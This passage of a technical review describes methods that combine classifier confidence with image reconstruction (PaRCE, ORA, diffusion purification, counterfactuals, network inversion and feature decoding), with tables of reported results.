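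Calibration means choosing z, in steps of 0.05, to bring the average score on held-out familiar images as close as possible to the network's accuracy on them. This is a weak form of calibration, equivalent to computing the expected calibration error with a single bin. It also mixes familiarity with confidence. If a network is 90% accurate on familiar images but its confidence averages 0.97, the familiarity factor must average about 0.93 on them, even though the images are familiar. Since the factor never exceeds 1, it cannot correct an underconfident network such as the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested.

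### Better at novelty than at mistakes

Pohland and Tomlin tested the score on three image collections related to robot navigation. For classifiers trained on an empty moon, the unfamiliar images were lunar scenes with astronauts or buildings. For those trained on German signs for speed limits above 20 km/h, they were signs for 20 km/h. For those trained on a park's woods and grass, they were parts of the park near a pavilion. The table compares the score's AUROCs with those of the distance to the nearest training features.

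| Groups compared | Images | Softmax confidence | PaRCE | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | Lunar | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Right and wrong answers | Speed signs | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Right and wrong answers | Park | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Right answers and unfamiliar images | Lunar | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Right answers and unfamiliar images | Speed signs | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
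| Right answers and unfamiliar images | Park | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On the lunar and park images, PaRCE detected novelty far better than softmax confidence but was worse at detecting mistakes on familiar images. In the park, PaRCE scored only 0.58 at separating right from wrong answers, while temperature scaling alone scored 0.87. Multiplying confidence by familiarity can rank a wrong answer above a right one. For example, a right answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a familiarity of 0.80 scores 0.76, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.85 and a familiarity of 1 scores 0.85.

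There was no gain on the speed signs. One likely reason is that a sign for 20 differs from familiar signs by only one digit. Even if the autoencoder draws the wrong digit, most pixels still match and the average loss stays low.

A regional version of the score partly addresses this. It hides one segment of the image at a time, has a network fill the gap, and measures the loss in that segment alone. Its AUROC for separating unfamiliar pixels from familiar ones in the same images was 0.98 on lunar scenes, 0.89 on speed signs and 0.74 on park scenes, where the best competing method reached 0.92. Pohland and Tomlin attribute the park result to the algorithm that divides images into segments.

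Another experiment is more relevant to calibrated uncertainty because the correct labels were still on the network's list. Pohland and Tomlin changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation of familiar images and grouped the changes by the accuracy that remained. PaRCE separated changes that left accuracy at 90% or more from those that pushed it below 50%, with AUROCs of 0.83, 0.87 and 0.87 on the three collections, compared with 0.57, 0.80 and 0.57 for softmax confidence. Familiarity therefore carried information about accuracy that softmax confidence lacked. But these AUROCs do not show that the score matches the accuracy in any group.

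### Choosing among candidate reconstructions

A damaged image may have several plausible reconstructions, and a classifier's confidence can help to decide between them. A candidate also has to resemble the input, because if confidence were the only criterion, a perfect drawing of a 7 would score highest whatever the original showed.

*The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition* (Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky, 2024) presents ORA, a model that uses both criteria. The paper proposes ORA as an account of how human vision copes with noise and partly hidden objects. For each of the ten digits, ORA has a vector whose length indicates how likely that digit is to be present. A decoder turns each vector into a picture of that digit as it might look in this image. ORA scores each picture by how closely it matches the input, then multiplies this score by the likelihood of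 the digit.

Suppose that, for a noisy image of a 3, ORA assigns a likelihood of 0.50 to "5" and 0.45 to "3", but its reconstruction of a 5 has a match score of 0.6 and its reconstruction of a 3 has 0.9. Multiplying likelihood by match score gives 0.30 for the 5 and 0.405 for the 3, so ORA picks the 3, whereas likelihood alone would have picked the 5.

ORA then uses the chosen picture as a mask. It blanks out every part of the input outside the drawn digit and classifies what is left. It repeats the process until it is confident enough, meaning that the entropy of its class probabilities falls below a threshold, or until it has made five passes.

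Ahn and colleagues trained ORA and ordinary networks on clean digits and tested them on MNIST-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, blur and spatter. The figures are average accuracies over five training runs.

| Encoder | ORA | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.8% | 81.9% |

The best version of ORA beat the best ordinary network by 2.9 points. When both used a ResNet-18 encoder, ORA led by almost 10 points, but with the small encoder it did slightly worse. An older design that learns to reconstruct digits but doesn't feed the reconstruction back reached only 75.1%, so reconstruction alone did not explain the gain.

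Ahn and colleagues also tested the ResNet-18 version with parts removed. Without the mask, accuracy fell by more than 6 points. Without the step that compares the candidate pictures with the input, ORA comes closest to choosing by confidence alone. Removing that step hardly changed accuracy, although ORA needed more passes to reach a confident answer. These results suggest that most of the benefit came from masking out noise rather than from choosing a better candidate, but with the small encoder the comparison did affect accuracy.

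ORA's mistakes show how noise can both cause a wrong reconstruction and make it match the image. ORA sometimes joined specks of noise into a line, turning a 4 into a 9, or treated a zigzag as part of a digit, turning a 1 into a 7. The false 9 then matched the noisy image quite well because the specks that formed the line were in the image.

The model also worked on photographs in 16 everyday categories. When the corruption was severe, it was more accurate than a ResNet-50 on several types of corruption, by more than 7 points on average and by up to 35% for one type of noise. The ResNet-50 did better on pixelated images. Ahn and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

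Other systems avoid choosing a single candidate. *Back to the Source* (2022) uses a diffusion model, the same type of generator as Stable Diffusion, to make a test image look more like the training data. Because the result is sometimes harder to recognise than the original, the method classifies both and averages the probabilities:

final answer = the class c with the largest ½ × (p_c for the original + p_c for the reconstruction)

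A more confident prediction has more influence on this average. If the classifier gives "dog" 0.60 and "cat" 0.40 for the original image, but 0.05 and 0.95 for the reconstruction, the averages are 0.325 and 0.675, and the answer is "cat". Whether that answer is right depends on whether the reconstruction repaired the image or added cat features that were not there.

*pix2gestalt* (2024) draws the hidden parts of partly covered objects. To recognise an object, it completes the picture and passes the result to CLIP, which classifies it. Many completions are possible, so to find the object's outline it generates several and takes a majority vote on which pixels belong to the object. CLIP's confidence plays no part in the vote.

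There is little evidence for choosing among finished reconstructions by confidence alone, and none of these three studies tests it against other methods. ORA's results support a combination of class likelihood, resemblance to the input and masking.

### What images optimised for confidence look like

Generating new images to raise a score shows more directly what makes the score high. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) did this with their own PaRCE score. They started from 600 low-scoring images per collection and searched for similar images with high scores to explain what was wrong with the originals.

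One method changes the pixels directly, in small steps that minimise

loss = −PaRCE score of the new image + γ × distance from the original

where γ sets how much resemblance matters. Others work through the autoencoder. The simplest takes its reconstruction as the new image, and another adjusts the code until the decoded image scores highly. The table gives results for speed signs. Visible change is a measure of how different two images look, and the Fréchet distance compares a whole set of images with real, familiar ones. Lower values mean a closer match on both.

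| Images | Reached a high score | Visible change | Fréchet distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0% | 0 | 29.8 |
| Changed pixels | 98.3% | 0.01 | 83.6 |
| Plain reconstruction | 74.7% | 0.49 | 8.7 |
| Adjusted code | 100% | 0.47 | 8.5 |

Changing the pixels almost always raised the score and hardly altered the image, but it made the set much less realistic than the flawed originals. The brightness or noise that had caused the low score often remained. On lunar images the same method did less harm, raising the distance only from 10.8 to 12.4.

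The decoder can only produce images of the kind it has learned, so its reconstructions looked realistic and often corrected the real fault, such as by removing noise or an astronaut. They were also much further from the originals. One reconstruction of a 20 km/h sign replaced the 2 with a digit from a familiar sign. It looked like a proper speed limit sign and got a high score, but it showed the wrong limit.

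In *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) dealt with the same problem, but with no input for the reconstructions to stay close to. They wanted to find out how much of the training data someone could recover from a shared model. They used network inversion, which trains a generator to produce images that a trained classifier assigns to a chosen label. They note that standard inversion yields arbitrary images that get the chosen label but need not look like training data.

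To get closer to the training data, they kept the demand for high confidence and added four conditions:

- The label must survive small changes to the image, since training exposes a classifier to many variations of each class.
- The image must produce only a small gradient in the classifier's weights, because training has already adjusted the weights to fit the real examples.
- Neighbouring pixels must have similar values.
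- Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

The smoothness penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while the same rise in two equal steps adds only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the penalty discourages isolated specks. These conditions favour images that resemble the training data in general, but none of them would make an image faithful to a particular photograph.

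### What the classifier's own features preserve

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, examined which details an ordinary classifier's features keep. They left the trained classifier unchanged and trained only a decoder to rebuild images from one of its layers. Decoders themselves blur images, so the researchers also trained a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder learned to reconstruct images. A loss of detail can be attributed to the classifier only if it doesn't also appear in the reference autoencoder's reconstructions.

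Images decoded from the classifier looked more typical than the originals. Handbags kept a standard shape but lost their grey tones, and a palm tree's branches drooped in the usual way. A 9 that the classifier had mistaken for a 7 turned into a 7 over successive layers. The classifier also mislabelled a photograph of a Black girl. In the decoded images, she first had a more common hairstyle and was finally replaced by a white woman.

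The table gives results for a VGG network's last hidden layer. The accuracy columns refer to new classifiers trained only on the rebuilt images.

| Images | Reconstruction loss, classifier | Reconstruction loss, reference | Accuracy, classifier | Accuracy, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.139 | 0.012 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.109 | 0.017 | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 41% | 37% |

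The classifier's features preserved much less of the image, but what they preserved was about as useful for naming the object, or slightly more so. Schneider and Vlachos can shift this balance with a training loss for the decoder that has two parts:

loss = (1 − α) × pixel error + α × classification error

With α = 0, the decoder reconstructs the input as closely as the features allow. Raising α favors images that the classifier labels correctly, even if they look less like the input.

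Like the reference here, PaRCE's autoencoder learns to rebuild images, so it may capture details that the classifier ignores. A low loss therefore does not show that the classifier's own features describe the input well. The difference can still be useful, because a separate autoencoder trained on digits may fail to rebuild a shoe even when the classifier's features for the shoe match those of a 7.
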